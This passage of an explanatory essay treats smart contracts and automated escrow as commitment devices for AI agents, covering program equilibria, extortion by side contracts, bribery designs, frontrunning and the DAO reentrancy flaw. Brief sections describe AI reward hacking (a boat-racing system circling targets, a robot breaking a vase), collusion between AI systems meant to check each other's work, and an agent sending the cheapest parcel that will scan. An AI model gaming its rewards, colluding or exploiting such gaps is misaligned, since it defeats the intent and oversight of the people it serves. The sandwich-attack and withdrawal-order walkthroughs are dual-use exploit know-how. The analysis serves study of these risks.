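# Smart contracts and automated escrow as commitment devices: the record of failure and what it shows about agreements among AI agents

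## What a smart contract is and how code can bind its parties

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when the conditions in its code are met. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which keep copies of it and agree on the order and results of transactions. People use smart contracts to lend, trade and hold deposits, mostly in cryptocurrency, and the best-known blockchain for running them is Ethereum, which opened in 2015. Smart contracts are attractive because two parties who trust neither each other nor a court may still be able to trust the program. Many contracts have done what their users wanted, but others have lost everything they held to people who used the code in ways its programmers never intended. This record is now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools, because those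 tools now include wallets and contracts.

### The problem of who moves first

Suppose a machine part is worth 130 to a buyer and 70 to the seller, and they agree on a price of 100. Each would gain 30 from the trade. They live far apart and will never deal again. If the buyer pays first, the seller can ship the part and gain 30, or keep both the part and the money and gain 100. If the seller ships first, the buyer can pay and gain 30, or keep the part without paying and gain 130. Each can work out what the other would do, so neither goes first and the trade does not happen.

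Thomas Hobbes described the problem in 1651, writing in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* (Standard Ebooks edition) that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". His remedy was a common power with enough force to compel performance. In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, Greif (2000) treats the problem as a question for economic history. People must recognise that a trade would benefit them and be able to commit to their side of it. Societies have built different institutions to make that commitment possible.

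A commitment device prevents or penalizes a later choice so that others can rely on a promise. In the example, a penalty of more than 70 for keeping the money without shipping would work, because cheating would then earn the seller less than the 30 he makes by shipping. An arrangement that prevented him from taking the money without shipping would also work.

Courts deter cheating by penalizing it. To use them, a cheated buyer has to find the seller, prove the breach, and win a judgment that somebody will enforce where the seller lives. The economist Avinash Dixit notes in *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* that making laws and setting up the institutions to enforce them has a fixed cost, which a large community of traders can bear more easily than a small one. Even where those institutions exist, few people will sue across a border over $100.

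Reputation can enforce agreements without a state. Dixit notes that small networks of traders can deter cheating through their own norms and sanctions, provided that members watch each other and share what they see. Both tasks get harder as the network grows. But Milgrom, North and Weingast find that reputation systems also have economies of scale and need enough traders and trades to work. Courts and reputation therefore offer little protection for a one-off sale between strangers.

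In escrow, a third party or code holds assets until the parties have met the conditions of a deal. When a third party does this, the buyer pays the escrow agent, the seller ships the goods, and the agent releases the money after checking that they arrived. Most open shopping sites work this way, according to Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, who also lists the drawbacks. The agent charges a fee, which at Amazon ran from 6 to 25 percent of the price. It sees the parties' personal data and trading history, and it has to obey the law of its own country, which may forbid a sale that is legal for both buyer and seller. *Escrow*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adds the risk that money under the agent's sole control will be stolen or mishandled.

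### Szabo's proposal

Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, proposed smart contracts in the early 1990s. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined one as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". He wanted these protocols to reduce the need for trusted intermediaries and the cost of fraud, arbitration and enforcement. He observed that digital cash, which already existed in prototype, handled only half of a sale, and that a full sale also needed a protocol guaranteeing that the product would arrive if and only if the customer paid.

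Szabo's best-known example is a car bought on credit. If the owner stops paying, the contract gives control of the car's digital keys back to the bank, which may be cheaper and more effective than sending a repo man. Szabo recognized that the contract would also need a way to remove the lien permanently after the last payment, and exceptions for hardship and for situations such as the car doing 75 mph on the freeway.

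Two years later, in a longer essay with the same title, Szabo (1996) distinguished reactive security, such as a court that acts after a breach, from proactive security, such as a combination lock that makes a breach harder to commit. He wanted smart contracts to replace reactive security with proactive security as much as possible. He described the vending machine, which takes coins and gives out snacks by a fixed rule with no clerk present, as an ancestor of the smart contract. He added that the money in the till should be less than it costs to break the machine open. A weak lock is therefore enough for a small till, but a contract holding hundreds of millions of dollars needs much stronger protection.

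Szabo called these contracts "smart" only because they could do more than paper ones. "No use of artificial intelligence is implied", he wrote. He was also careful not to overstate what they could do. The abstract of *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (Szabo, 1997) says that cryptography can secure many relationships against breach "up to considerations of time, user interface, and completeness of the algorithmic specification". A specification states what a program is supposed to do, so that someone can check the code against it. If the specification leaves something out, a perfectly secure program will leave it out too.

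By 2014 the meaning of the term had changed. According to Agoric's *Smart Contracts*, when Vitalik Buterin introduced Ethereum, he defined a smart contract as, in essence, an automated agent with an address and a balance on the network. That definition doesn't require an agreement between parties, and the term now means a program that holds and moves assets, whether or not it expresses one.

### How a contract runs

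To create a smart contract, a developer writes the program, usually in a language called Solidity, and sends it to the network in a transaction that names no recipient. The network stores the code at a new address, which it computes from the developer's address and the number of transactions the developer has sent. PlatON's *Introduction to Smart Contracts*, a copy of an older edition of the Solidity manual, describes this process. Anyone who can pay the fee can create a contract. No authority vets the code beforehand, although careful developers pay for an audit by security specialists.

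The contract's new address can hold a balance like any other account. Only the contract's code can transfer that balance, whereas an ordinary account pays out when the holder of its secret key signs a transaction. Users send assets to the address and call the contract's functions, the operations it offers. Anyone can call these functions unless the code restricts who may. *Introduction to smart contracts*, in Ethereum's developer documentation, gives the example of a cupcake machine that anyone can buy from but only the owner can refill. A contract runs only when a transaction triggers it, so even a payment due on a certain date waits until some account sends one.

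Validators, the computer operators that propose and confirm blocks of transactions, then process the call. Every computer on the network has the same code and gets the same result from running it, as Dummies' *Basics of Ethereum smart contracts* explains, so one dishonest operator cannot simply report that the contract paid him. The network also settles on a single order of transactions, so if two transactions spend the same money, the second fails.

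Finally, the change a transaction makes is, in the manual's words, "either not done at all or completely applied". If any step fails, the network undoes all the earlier steps, and the sender loses only the fee. This property, called atomicity, removes the problem of who moves first when both halves of a trade are on the ledger. One transaction can move a token from Alice to Bob and another from Bob to Alice, so neither has to deliver before the other.

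Decentralized finance (DeFi), the lending, trading and other financial services that smart contracts run, depends heavily on this. A DeFi loan usually requires collateral, assets that the borrower pledges and the lender keeps if the borrower does not repay. Atomicity permits an exception, the flash loan, which the borrower takes and repays within one transaction. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender still has the money, so the loan needs no collateral. A person with almost no capital can therefore borrow a large sum for the length of one transaction.

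### The delivery escrow

A machine part is not on the ledger. For the buyer and the seller of the first example, the obvious contract is an escrow. The buyer locks 100 in it, the contract pays the seller when somebody confirms delivery, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund after seven days. In outline the code has three functions:

```
deposit:  the buyer sends 100; record the time
confirm:  if the caller is the agreed confirmer
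          and the 100 is still here, pay it to the seller
refund:   if seven days have passed since the deposit
          and the 100 is still here, pay it to the buyer
```

The deposit binds the buyer in one respect, because she can no longer spend the money elsewhere. The seller can see the money on the public ledger. How much more the deposit achieves depends on who confirms delivery.

According to Ethereum's documentation, smart contracts are deliberately prevented from fetching facts from outside the chain, because relying on outside information could endanger the agreement among the computers that keep the ledger. A contract that depends on such facts needs an oracle, a source that supplies what the contract cannot observe itself, such as a price or whether goods arrived. If the seller is the oracle, he can confirm delivery without shipping. If the buyer is the oracle, she can take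 the part, say nothing, and collect her refund on the eighth day, which leaves her with a gain of 130, the same as she would have made by cheating without a contract. If the courier is the oracle, both parties have to trust the courier. Goharshady reports that escrows with a third party are more widely used on Ethereum than those without one, presumably because a human can then settle disputes.

Now suppose the part arrives cracked and is worth only 60 to the buyer. A judge might award her a discount. The code can only pay the seller the full 100 if there is a confirmation, which leaves the buyer down 40, or return the 100 to her if there is none, which leaves the seller with nothing for his part. The parties never said what should happen in this case, so theirs is an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. All real contracts are incomplete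 to some degree, and courts fill the gaps with default rules and their reading of what the parties meant. The program instead pays out the 100 according to whichever condition is met. Ethereum's guide for beginners, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, presents this as a strength, since two judges may read the same clause differently while the code gives the same result in the same circumstances. But the consistency helps only when the clause covers the case, because otherwise the code repeats a result the parties never agreed on.

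A buyer may be silent because she is cheating, because she is ill or because she has lost her key, among other reasons. The outline above resolves every silence in her favour. Goharshady describes contracts with the opposite default, which treat silence as confirmation that the goods arrived, so a seller who never shipped can still be paid if the buyer is ill. In a third design, "Safe Remote Purchase" from PlatON's *Solidity by Example*, each side locks twice the price, here 200, and the contract keeps all 400 until the buyer confirms. She then gets 100 back and the seller gets 300. A buyer who has received the part loses 100 by staying silent, so she has a reason to confirm. But there is no deadline, so if the parcel disappears and neither side gives way, the money stays locked forever. The manual says the contract "of course does not solve the problem", and Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases*,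 which ports the example to another language, likewise presents it as one design among several. Goharshady argues that if both parties are rational, no contract for physical goods can be safe from extortion without a third party.

CSIRO warns that a deadline of "within seven days" is ambiguous until the contract says when the clock starts, and whether the seller must have shipped by then or the buyer must have received the goods. The outline starts the clock at the deposit, which puts the risk of slow post on the seller even though nobody decided that it should. The function *confirm* also has no time limit, so if the courier confirms on day nine and nobody has yet called *refund*, the seller gets paid. If both calls arrive together, whichever one the validators put first determines who gets the money. The parties most likely never thought about these outcomes.

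The gap between code and intent is the difference between what the code permits and what the parties meant to agree to. An exploit uses a contract's code to take assets in a way its authors did not intend. The buyer's silence is a small exploit. In the large ones too, the code accepted every step and nobody had to break any cryptography.

When such a flaw comes to light, someone may be able to change the code, although the usual view is that nobody can. CSIRO's guide rests the security of the escrow on code that is immutable after deployment, and a user on Ethereum cannot reverse a transaction. But many contracts have an owner. One payment contract in the Solidity manual includes a function called *kill*, which lets the owner destroy the contract and collect whatever is left in it. Other contracts load part of their code from a second address while they run, and whoever can substitute a different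 address can change what the contract does. An admin key is a cryptographic key that lets its holder change, pause or empty a contract. If the seller holds one for the delivery escrow, the buyer's 100 is safe only as long as the seller is honest. A common precaution is to require several signatures, for instance four of seven, so that the parties rely on four keyholders not colluding instead of on one person's honesty.

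A smart contract also depends on the people who run the ledger. In a rollback, validators discard recent blocks and restart from an earlier state. In a hard fork, they change the blockchain's rules and split off a new version of the ledger, while those who refuse stay on the old one. Most of Ethereum's community chose a hard fork in 2016 to undo an exploit of the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract.

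### Why AI agents might use coded commitments

Szabo expected from the start that the parties would use software agents to act for them. The case for coded commitments is in some ways stronger for today's AI agents than it was for human users.

The first difficulty is legal, because an AI agent generally cannot own property or sue in its own name, and a counterparty cannot usefully sue it either. Often a person or company can be held responsible for the agent, and then ordinary contract law may be enough. When nobody can be found, or the responsible party is in another country, the counterparty cannot rely on a court. Using a blockchain requires less. An Ethereum account needs a pair of cryptographic keys but no username or registration, and the network accepts a valid signature regardless of who or what produced it.

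Speed also matters, because two agents may agree on a job, do it and move on within minutes. The job may pay far less than a lawyer's letter costs, and by the time a court ruled a year later, both agents would have been shut down or replaced. A contract that already holds the money can pay at the end of the job.

Agents will also deal with strangers, and reputation works badly when strangers can change their names. Szabo noted in 1996 that keys are not necessarily tied to identities and that linking the two is harder than it first appears. An agent that cheats under one key can easily generate another. A deposit does not depend on knowing who the other party is, because the contract can take it from whichever key posted it.

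Another possible advantage concerns what Szabo called "smart fine print", actions of the software that a party to the deal cannot see. His example was a supermarket till that linked shoppers' names to their purchases without the shoppers or even the clerks knowing. The code of a smart contract is usually open to inspection, but most people who deposit money in one cannot read it and rely on its developers or on an audit. A buyer's AI agent that reads code well could check the delivery escrow before paying in and might notice that *confirm* has no deadline, and the seller's agent could notice this too.

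## What game theory and contract theory predict

An agent that can read another party's contract can make its own behaviour depend on what the contract says. Game theorists have studied such conditional commitments since the 1980s, and many of their results favour coded agreements, because programs that read each other can cooperate where promises fail. Later work on smart contracts found that a party can also use this ability to extort the other. Contract theory gives separate reasons to expect trouble when code has to settle a case it wasn't written to cover.

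### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which a player who defects gains 1 and reduces the other player's payoff by 2. The table gives player A's payoff first.

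| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by defecting, and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player still earns more by breaking the promise.

Now suppose each player submits a program instead of a choice, and each program reads the other's code before acting. One simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If A switches to anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program to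 a 1984 paper by McAfee.

Matching text is a fragile test because, as Critch points out, the program would defect against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code. More robust programs check what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No opponent can exploit it. Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

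A program can also run a copy of its opponent and do whatever the copy does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. With three players, each copy has to simulate two others, so the number of copies grows exponentially.

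Blockchains suit these ideas well because everyone can see a contract's code and, if nobody holds an admin key, its owner cannot replace it. They make even the crude matching test useful. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, note that no program can decide in general what another program will do, but a contract only has to check whether the other party's deployed code exactly matches an agreed text.

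AI agents themselves are much harder to inspect. Duclaux and colleagues observe that one agent can often only query another as a black box, or may have no information about it except which company made it. They modelled this partial transparency in prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that cooperation rose as the programs had more information about each other. A smart contract avoids part of the problem because the other side needs to read only the contract, not the agent behind it. But the agent is then bound only by what the contract controls.

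Cooperation between the programs may also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, for example between two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation doesn't have to be fair to the players either. In 2010 Kalai and co-authors proved what they called a commitment folk theorem, which shows that with suitable conditional commitments, players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. In the game above, A could submit a program that defects half the time if B's program always cooperates, and always defects if it doesn't. If B's program always cooperates, A would average 2.5 and B would average 1, the same as B gets when both defect, but B could not do better by switching to another program.

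### Adding deposits to the delivery escrow

Most trades can rely on a deposit instead of programs that prove theorems about each other. In the earlier example, the machine part is worth 130 to the buyer and 70 to the seller, and the price is 100. Suppose the buyer locks the price plus a deposit of 50, and the seller locks a deposit of 50. The contract holds all 200 until both confirm, then pays the seller 150 and returns 50 to the buyer. The seller always wants to confirm, so the outcome depends on whether he ships and what the buyer does next. The table compares each outcome with no trade.

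| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships, buyer confirms | 30 | 30 |
| Seller ships, buyer refuses | −20 | −120 |
| Seller keeps the part, buyer confirms | −100 | 100 |
| Seller keeps the part, buyer refuses | −150 | −50 |

Once the part has arrived, refusing to confirm costs the buyer 50 and the seller 150, so confirming is the buyer's best reply, as in "Safe Remote Purchase".

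The deposits do less to make the seller ship. If he keeps the part, the buyer loses 100 by confirming and 150 by refusing, so a buyer who cares only about money confirms. A seller who expects this will not ship. He ships only if he believes she would rather lose another 50 than let him profit from keeping the part. If she could bind herself to confirm if and only if the part arrives, he would earn 30 by shipping and lose 50 by not shipping, and the trade would go through.

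The buyer could bind herself with a second contract. Suppose she writes a contract that joins the escrow in her place, and only that contract can send the confirmation. She would like its rule to be "confirm if the part arrives", but that rule needs an oracle to report the arrival. In this trade, a ransom rule such as "confirm if the seller has paid me another 140" is easier to code, because the payment is on the ledger and the contract can check it without an oracle.

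With the ransom rule in place, a seller who has shipped can pay 140 to get 150 back, or pay nothing and get nothing. Paying leaves him 110 worse off than if he had never traded, and not paying leaves him 120 worse off, so he pays and the buyer gains 170. Without the second contract, he could have ignored the demand, since she would lose 50 by carrying out her threat. Larger deposits don't solve this. A deposit of 500 from each side makes refusing much more expensive for an ordinary buyer, but it raises the ransom she can demand to almost 600.

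The seller can protect himself by reading the code at the buyer's address before he puts in his deposit, and refusing the deal if he finds such a rule. This works only if the buyer cannot transfer her right to confirm to a new contract after he has shipped. He could also commit, before she does, never to pay a ransom. But if each commits without knowing that the other has, the 200 stays locked in the contract forever.

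### Threats and bribes in published work

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) presents a general model of such threats. The model represents a game as a tree of possible moves and a smart contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's branches. A threat is empty if the player making it would back down when the time came, so cutting off the branch where she backs down makes the threat credible. Deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy one that removes no branches.

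Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the effect with a player who has a coin and another who can destroy everything, himself included. Ordinarily the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy himself over it. The second player gets the coin if he can deploy a contract that automatically triggers the destruction unless the first player hands the coin over. Landis and Schwartzbach call such moves Stackelberg attacks, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits before its rival does.

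They tested two published escrow designs against these attacks. One is the escrow for digital goods in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018), which uses two deposits. The seller first publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so the contract can check a disputed file itself. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari showed that honest play by both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which every choice is the best available when the player makes it.

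The seller begins the attack by committing to send a wrong file unless the buyer has bound herself to dispute the right one. Suppose the file is worth 130 to her, the price is 100 and her deposit is 20. If she ignores the threat, she gets a useless file, disputes it, recovers her money and gains nothing. If she complies, she gets the right file, disputes it falsely, and loses both the price and the deposit when the contract checks the hash. She still gains 10, so she complies.

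The seller ends up with the same amount as in an honest sale, and the attack works in the model only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent will choose to hurt the other. That is a weak motive for a business, although a seller who can make this threat could presumably ask for money instead. The attack also requires that both parties can deploy contracts and that the seller does so first. Otherwise, both still play honestly.

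The other design, by Schwartzbach, withstands second contracts whichever party commits first. A party to a dispute has to put up a further deposit, and an oracle then decides who was honest. The oracle may make mistakes, as long as it is right more than half the time. Because it sometimes rules for a buyer who lied, a seller who forces a buyer into a false dispute may lose, so he no longer has a reason to force one. Of the two designs compared, only this one holds up against second contracts, and it brings back a third party, the oracle.

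Threats of this kind can also benefit most of the people involved. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies the auctions in which users bid for space in the next block. One user can deploy a contract that gets that user's transaction into the block for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. The attack works if the users' valuations are not too far apart. All the users gain from the lower fees, and the operators who assemble blocks lose.

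Checking a contract for such attacks is difficult. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that finding the equilibrium of a game with an unlimited number of contracts is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems that hard. They give an efficient algorithm for two contracts in a game where everyone sees every move. Two agents could therefore check a simple escrow between themselves, but they could not expect to check a market where hundreds of parties can add contracts at any time.

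A briber and the person being bribed face the same problem of who moves first as the buyer and seller of the machine part, and neither can go to court. A contract that pays automatically when the ledger records the favour solves this for them. McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn published designs for bribing the operators of a blockchain in 2018. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) implements and evaluates three bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators. One buys validators' votes for the briber's own blocks, which can split the chain. Another pays validators to leave, which raises the briber's share of the remaining voting power. The third auctions off influence over the random numbers that Ethereum generates. These are research designs, but they matter for every agreement that depends on the ledger, because those agreements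 can be no more reliable than the validators who record them.

### What parties see and what code can check

The analysis so far assumes that the contract says what should happen in every case, which economists have long regarded as impossible in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews the reasons. People fail to foresee every circumstance, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time and money. They may also leave a point open because they expect to know more later, or keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal information. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

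A further reason, central to the work of the economist Oliver Hart and his co-authors, is that parties can often observe things they cannot prove to whoever enforces the contract. The buyer of a cracked part sees the crack, and the seller may privately admit that he packed it badly, but a judge has only photographs and two conflicting stories. Facts like these are observable but not verifiable, and a contract that depends on them is worth little. Code makes the problem worse because a smart contract can check only the ledger and its oracles, whereas a judge can at least look at photographs and question witnesses.

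If a contract cannot cover a case, somebody still has to decide it. Sanford Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that the owner makes that decision, and that ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the joint profit. Smart contracts allocate the same power, often without anyone having thought about it. In the escrow with two deposits, either party can block the payout, so each has a veto over every case the code leaves out. If a contract has an admin key, whoever holds the key can decide those cases.

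The parties can also renegotiate. The cracked part is worth 60 to the buyer, and the seller gave up something worth 70, so together they have lost 10. A rebate of 35 would split the loss evenly. The escrow does not prevent this, and a second contract could even pay the rebate automatically when the buyer confirms. But the provisions of the original contract set the terms on which the parties bargain over the new one, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write, drawing on Hart. If the buyer refused to confirm, she would lose 50 and the seller would lose 150, so she is in the stronger position even if the part is perfect. She could abuse that position by demanding 140, which economists call hold-up, and the ledger cannot distinguish such a demand from a fair request for 35.

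### Flexibility against credibility

Lawyers have made a related case against coded contracts. *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) argues that ordinary contracts save money by being vague. A company that hires a sales agent cannot list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and leaves a court to decide what that means if they disagree. This is efficient when a court can judge performance afterwards more cheaply than the parties can define it beforehand. A smart contract cannot apply such a phrase, so the parties have to spell out every term before it runs. That is expensive when the future is uncertain, and wasteful when both sides already follow the customs of their trade.

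Sklaroff also points to what happens after a breach. A supplier who is two days late usually gets a phone call rather than a lawsuit, because the customer wants to keep doing business with him. Code that deducts a penalty on the first late day removes that discretion. Sklaroff compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a 1970s system for exchanging orders between companies' computers. Its promoters also expected it to replace paper contracts. In his account, it succeeded in a more limited way because people stayed involved and could settle problems informally.

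His argument applies mainly to unchangeable contracts on open blockchains, so it is weaker where someone holds an admin key. AI agents may weaken another part of it by making detailed contracts cheaper to write, if they can draft and check a thousand clauses for a few cents. But adding clauses doesn't necessarily let the contract verify more, since a clause about cracks is useless if the code has no way to check whether the part is cracked.

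The reply to Sklaroff is that rigidity makes the promise credible. He accepts part of this, noting that smart contracts remove the possibility of breach and reduce the need to monitor the other party or go to court. Suppose a more flexible version of the delivery escrow lets the buyer deduct 40 by reporting a crack, and nobody can check her report. She will always report one. The seller then gets 60 for a part worth 70 to him, so he never ships.

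A rigid contract instead pays the full 100 when a reliable courier confirms delivery, whatever condition the part is in. The seller gains 30 every time. The buyer gains 30 if the part is sound and loses 40 if it is cracked. If the chance of a crack is *p*, her expected gain is 30(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 30 − 70*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 3/7, about 43 percent. She should accept the rigid contract even if a third of the parts arrive cracked. A cheap and honest judge would do better than either version, because the seller would have a reason to pack the part properly. The disagreement between Sklaroff and the defenders of rigid code therefore depends largely on how often cases the contract doesn't cover come up, and on whether anyone trustworthy can recognize them.

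But this calculation applies to unwritten cases that arise by chance, such as a cracked part, which happens at some rate regardless of what the contract says. When a contract holds millions of dollars, people look for flaws they can profit from, so a case that would almost never arise by chance can become certain. The loss may also be the entire balance instead of 40.

### Incomplete contracts and AI agents

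Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They treat the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, as a contract between the designer and the system. They argue that gaps in the reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps. In one of their examples, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a few targets without ever finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which can produce too many different outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

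Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't penalize breaking it. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need a similar source of norms outside the reward function.

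A smart contract that pays a robot for each box it carries would pay it even for a trip on which it broke a vase. An AI agent under a coded contract has two sets of literal instructions, and neither fills the gaps in the other. The contract may even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that strong rewards for a task one can measure draw effort away from tasks one cannot, which is why paying teachers by test scores can damage their teaching. Similarly, if an escrow pays when the courier scans a parcel, an agent under pressure to cut costs might learn to send the cheapest parcel that will scan.

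An agent might also have learned how people usually understand a deal, and walk around a vase in its path even if no clause requires it to. Escrow would work better between two such agents, but the commitment would then depend partly on their dispositions, and each agent would need some reason to trust the other's.

### Who decides the order

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, bring these literatures together. Researchers in cooperative AI often assume that agents can commit credibly to a program, a training method or a contract. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should learn from blockchains, where people attack working commitment devices for rewards that range from millions to billions of dollars. They also propose using blockchains to test AI agents under real incentives. Several of them work for the Ethereum Foundation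 or for Flashbots, which builds tools for the market in transaction ordering, so they know the attacks well but also have an interest in the platform they recommend. Their paper offers examples and a research agenda but no experiments.

Their main example is maximal extractable value, the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. Users' transactions are often publicly visible before a validator includes them. Whoever assembles the block can read them, work out what each will do, and insert other transactions just before (frontrunning) or just after (backrunning).

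An exchange contract might hold 1,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens and set its price by requiring that the number of dollars times the number of tokens equal one million after every trade. Ignoring fees, a user who pays in 100 dollars should get about 91 tokens. But if her order sets no minimum number of tokens, an attacker who sees it can first buy 91 tokens with 100 dollars of his own, which raises the price. Her 100 dollars then buy only about 76 tokens and raise the price again, so he can immediately sell his 91 tokens for about 118 dollars. He makes about 18 dollars with almost no risk, and she gets about a sixth fewer tokens than she would have without him.

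The exchange contract worked correctly throughout, but it did not guarantee the user a place in the queue, so the attacker needed no flaw in its code. The delivery escrow is vulnerable in the same way, since either party might pay a validator up to 100 to put a confirmation ahead of a refund, or the reverse.

This is relevant to AI agents because the attacker profits from the same transparency that lets programs cooperate. Sun and colleagues observe that an operator who can simulate the other agents as often as he likes may help them cooperate, but also has an advantage over all of them. The same is true outside blockchains. An auctioneer who sees everyone's bids can insert a fake bid just below the highest and make the winner pay more. An intermediary that vouches for what program an agent is running can take a bribe to lie about it, perhaps without any single agent being able to prove it.

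Sun and colleagues also question the common practice of letting a commitment fail and then punishing whoever broke it. Punishment deters cheating only if the penalty exceeds what the cheat can gain, and a fixed deposit cannot guarantee this when the possible gains vary enormously. They cite an April 2023 incident in which somebody exploited such a gap between penalty and gain in Ethereum's system for ordering transactions, causing a $20 million loss.

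### What the models assume

According to Landis and Schwartzbach, analysts usually conclude that a contract is secure after listing the moves it offers, finding the equilibrium, and checking that the code matches its specification. Landis and Schwartzbach compare this to a test in a laboratory dish, which may not predict what happens in a living body. In practice, players can also deploy contracts of their own. Their work drops the unrealistic assumption that players cannot do this, but almost all of the models still make other unrealistic assumptions.

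One assumption behind these predictions is that the code is correct. A game tree contains the moves the designer intended, and a bug adds others. If the function *confirm* in the delivery escrow doesn't check who is calling it, the seller can confirm his own delivery, and the calculation about deposits no longer describes the game. Formal verification, a mathematical check of code against its specification, can rule out many such errors, but Landis and Schwartzbach noted in 2023 that the vast majority of smart contracts had not gone through it.

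Another assumption is that the inputs are true. Sun and colleagues give the example of cars that follow a random signal at a crossing. In their model, a driver who obeys the signal earns 4.3 on average, and a driver who bribes the controller to favour him every time earns 7. Any single signal looks legitimate, so the other driver cannot detect the bribe from one crossing. An owner could also alter his car so that it misreads the signal. Both cars would still be running the programs they had committed to.

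The models also leave out people outside the agreement. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, and the delivery escrow has a buyer and a seller who both have money at stake. *FileBounty* (2020), another escrow with two deposits, includes a proof that suitable deposits make honesty the best strategy, but the analysis excludes even a malicious buyer who already has the file. On a public blockchain, a contract's caller may be a stranger who has no reputation to lose and gets his capital from a flash loan. The threat of losing a deposit cannot deter him if he hasn't posted one.

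## The DAO exploit of 2016 and the fork that undid it

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote most of its code. The public sale of its tokens began on 30 April 2016 and lasted 28 days. Buyers paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and used their tokens to vote on which projects the fund should back. Hinkes (2021) notes in *The Limits of Code Deference* that nobody had to give a name or click to accept any terms.

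The sale brought in about 11.5 million ether. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) valued this at $150 million on 26 May and described it as the largest crowdfunding event in history. The paper put The DAO's share of all ether at 16 percent, although the 82 million ether in existence that July implies about 14 percent. It called for a pause because the voting rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real opinion of a project.

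The promoters advertised The DAO with the slogan "code is law", and the published terms made it a rule. As Hinkes quotes them, the terms referred investors to the code at The DAO's address, and no other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees" to what the code contained. An open letter attributed to the attacker contains a longer version, which adds that if a description of the fund conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". Under such a rule, the buyer in the delivery escrow has fully kept the agreement even if she receives the part, stays silent and collects her refund.

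### How a contract can pay the same balance twice

Suppose a contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to Carol and 90 to other people. When Carol withdraws her money, the contract has to pay her and also change its record of what she is owed. It can do this in either order:

```
unsafe order                         safe order
1. look up the caller's balance      1. look up the caller's balance
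2. send the caller that amount       2. set the balance to 0
3. set the balance to 0              3. send the caller that amount
```

The unsafe order works if Carol uses an ordinary account. But she can also use a contract, and on Ethereum a payment to a contract can run that contract's code. The paying contract waits for this code to finish before going on to step 3. During the wait, Carol's contract can request another withdrawal while the record still shows a balance of 10.

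| | Carol's recorded balance | Left in the contract | Received by Carol |
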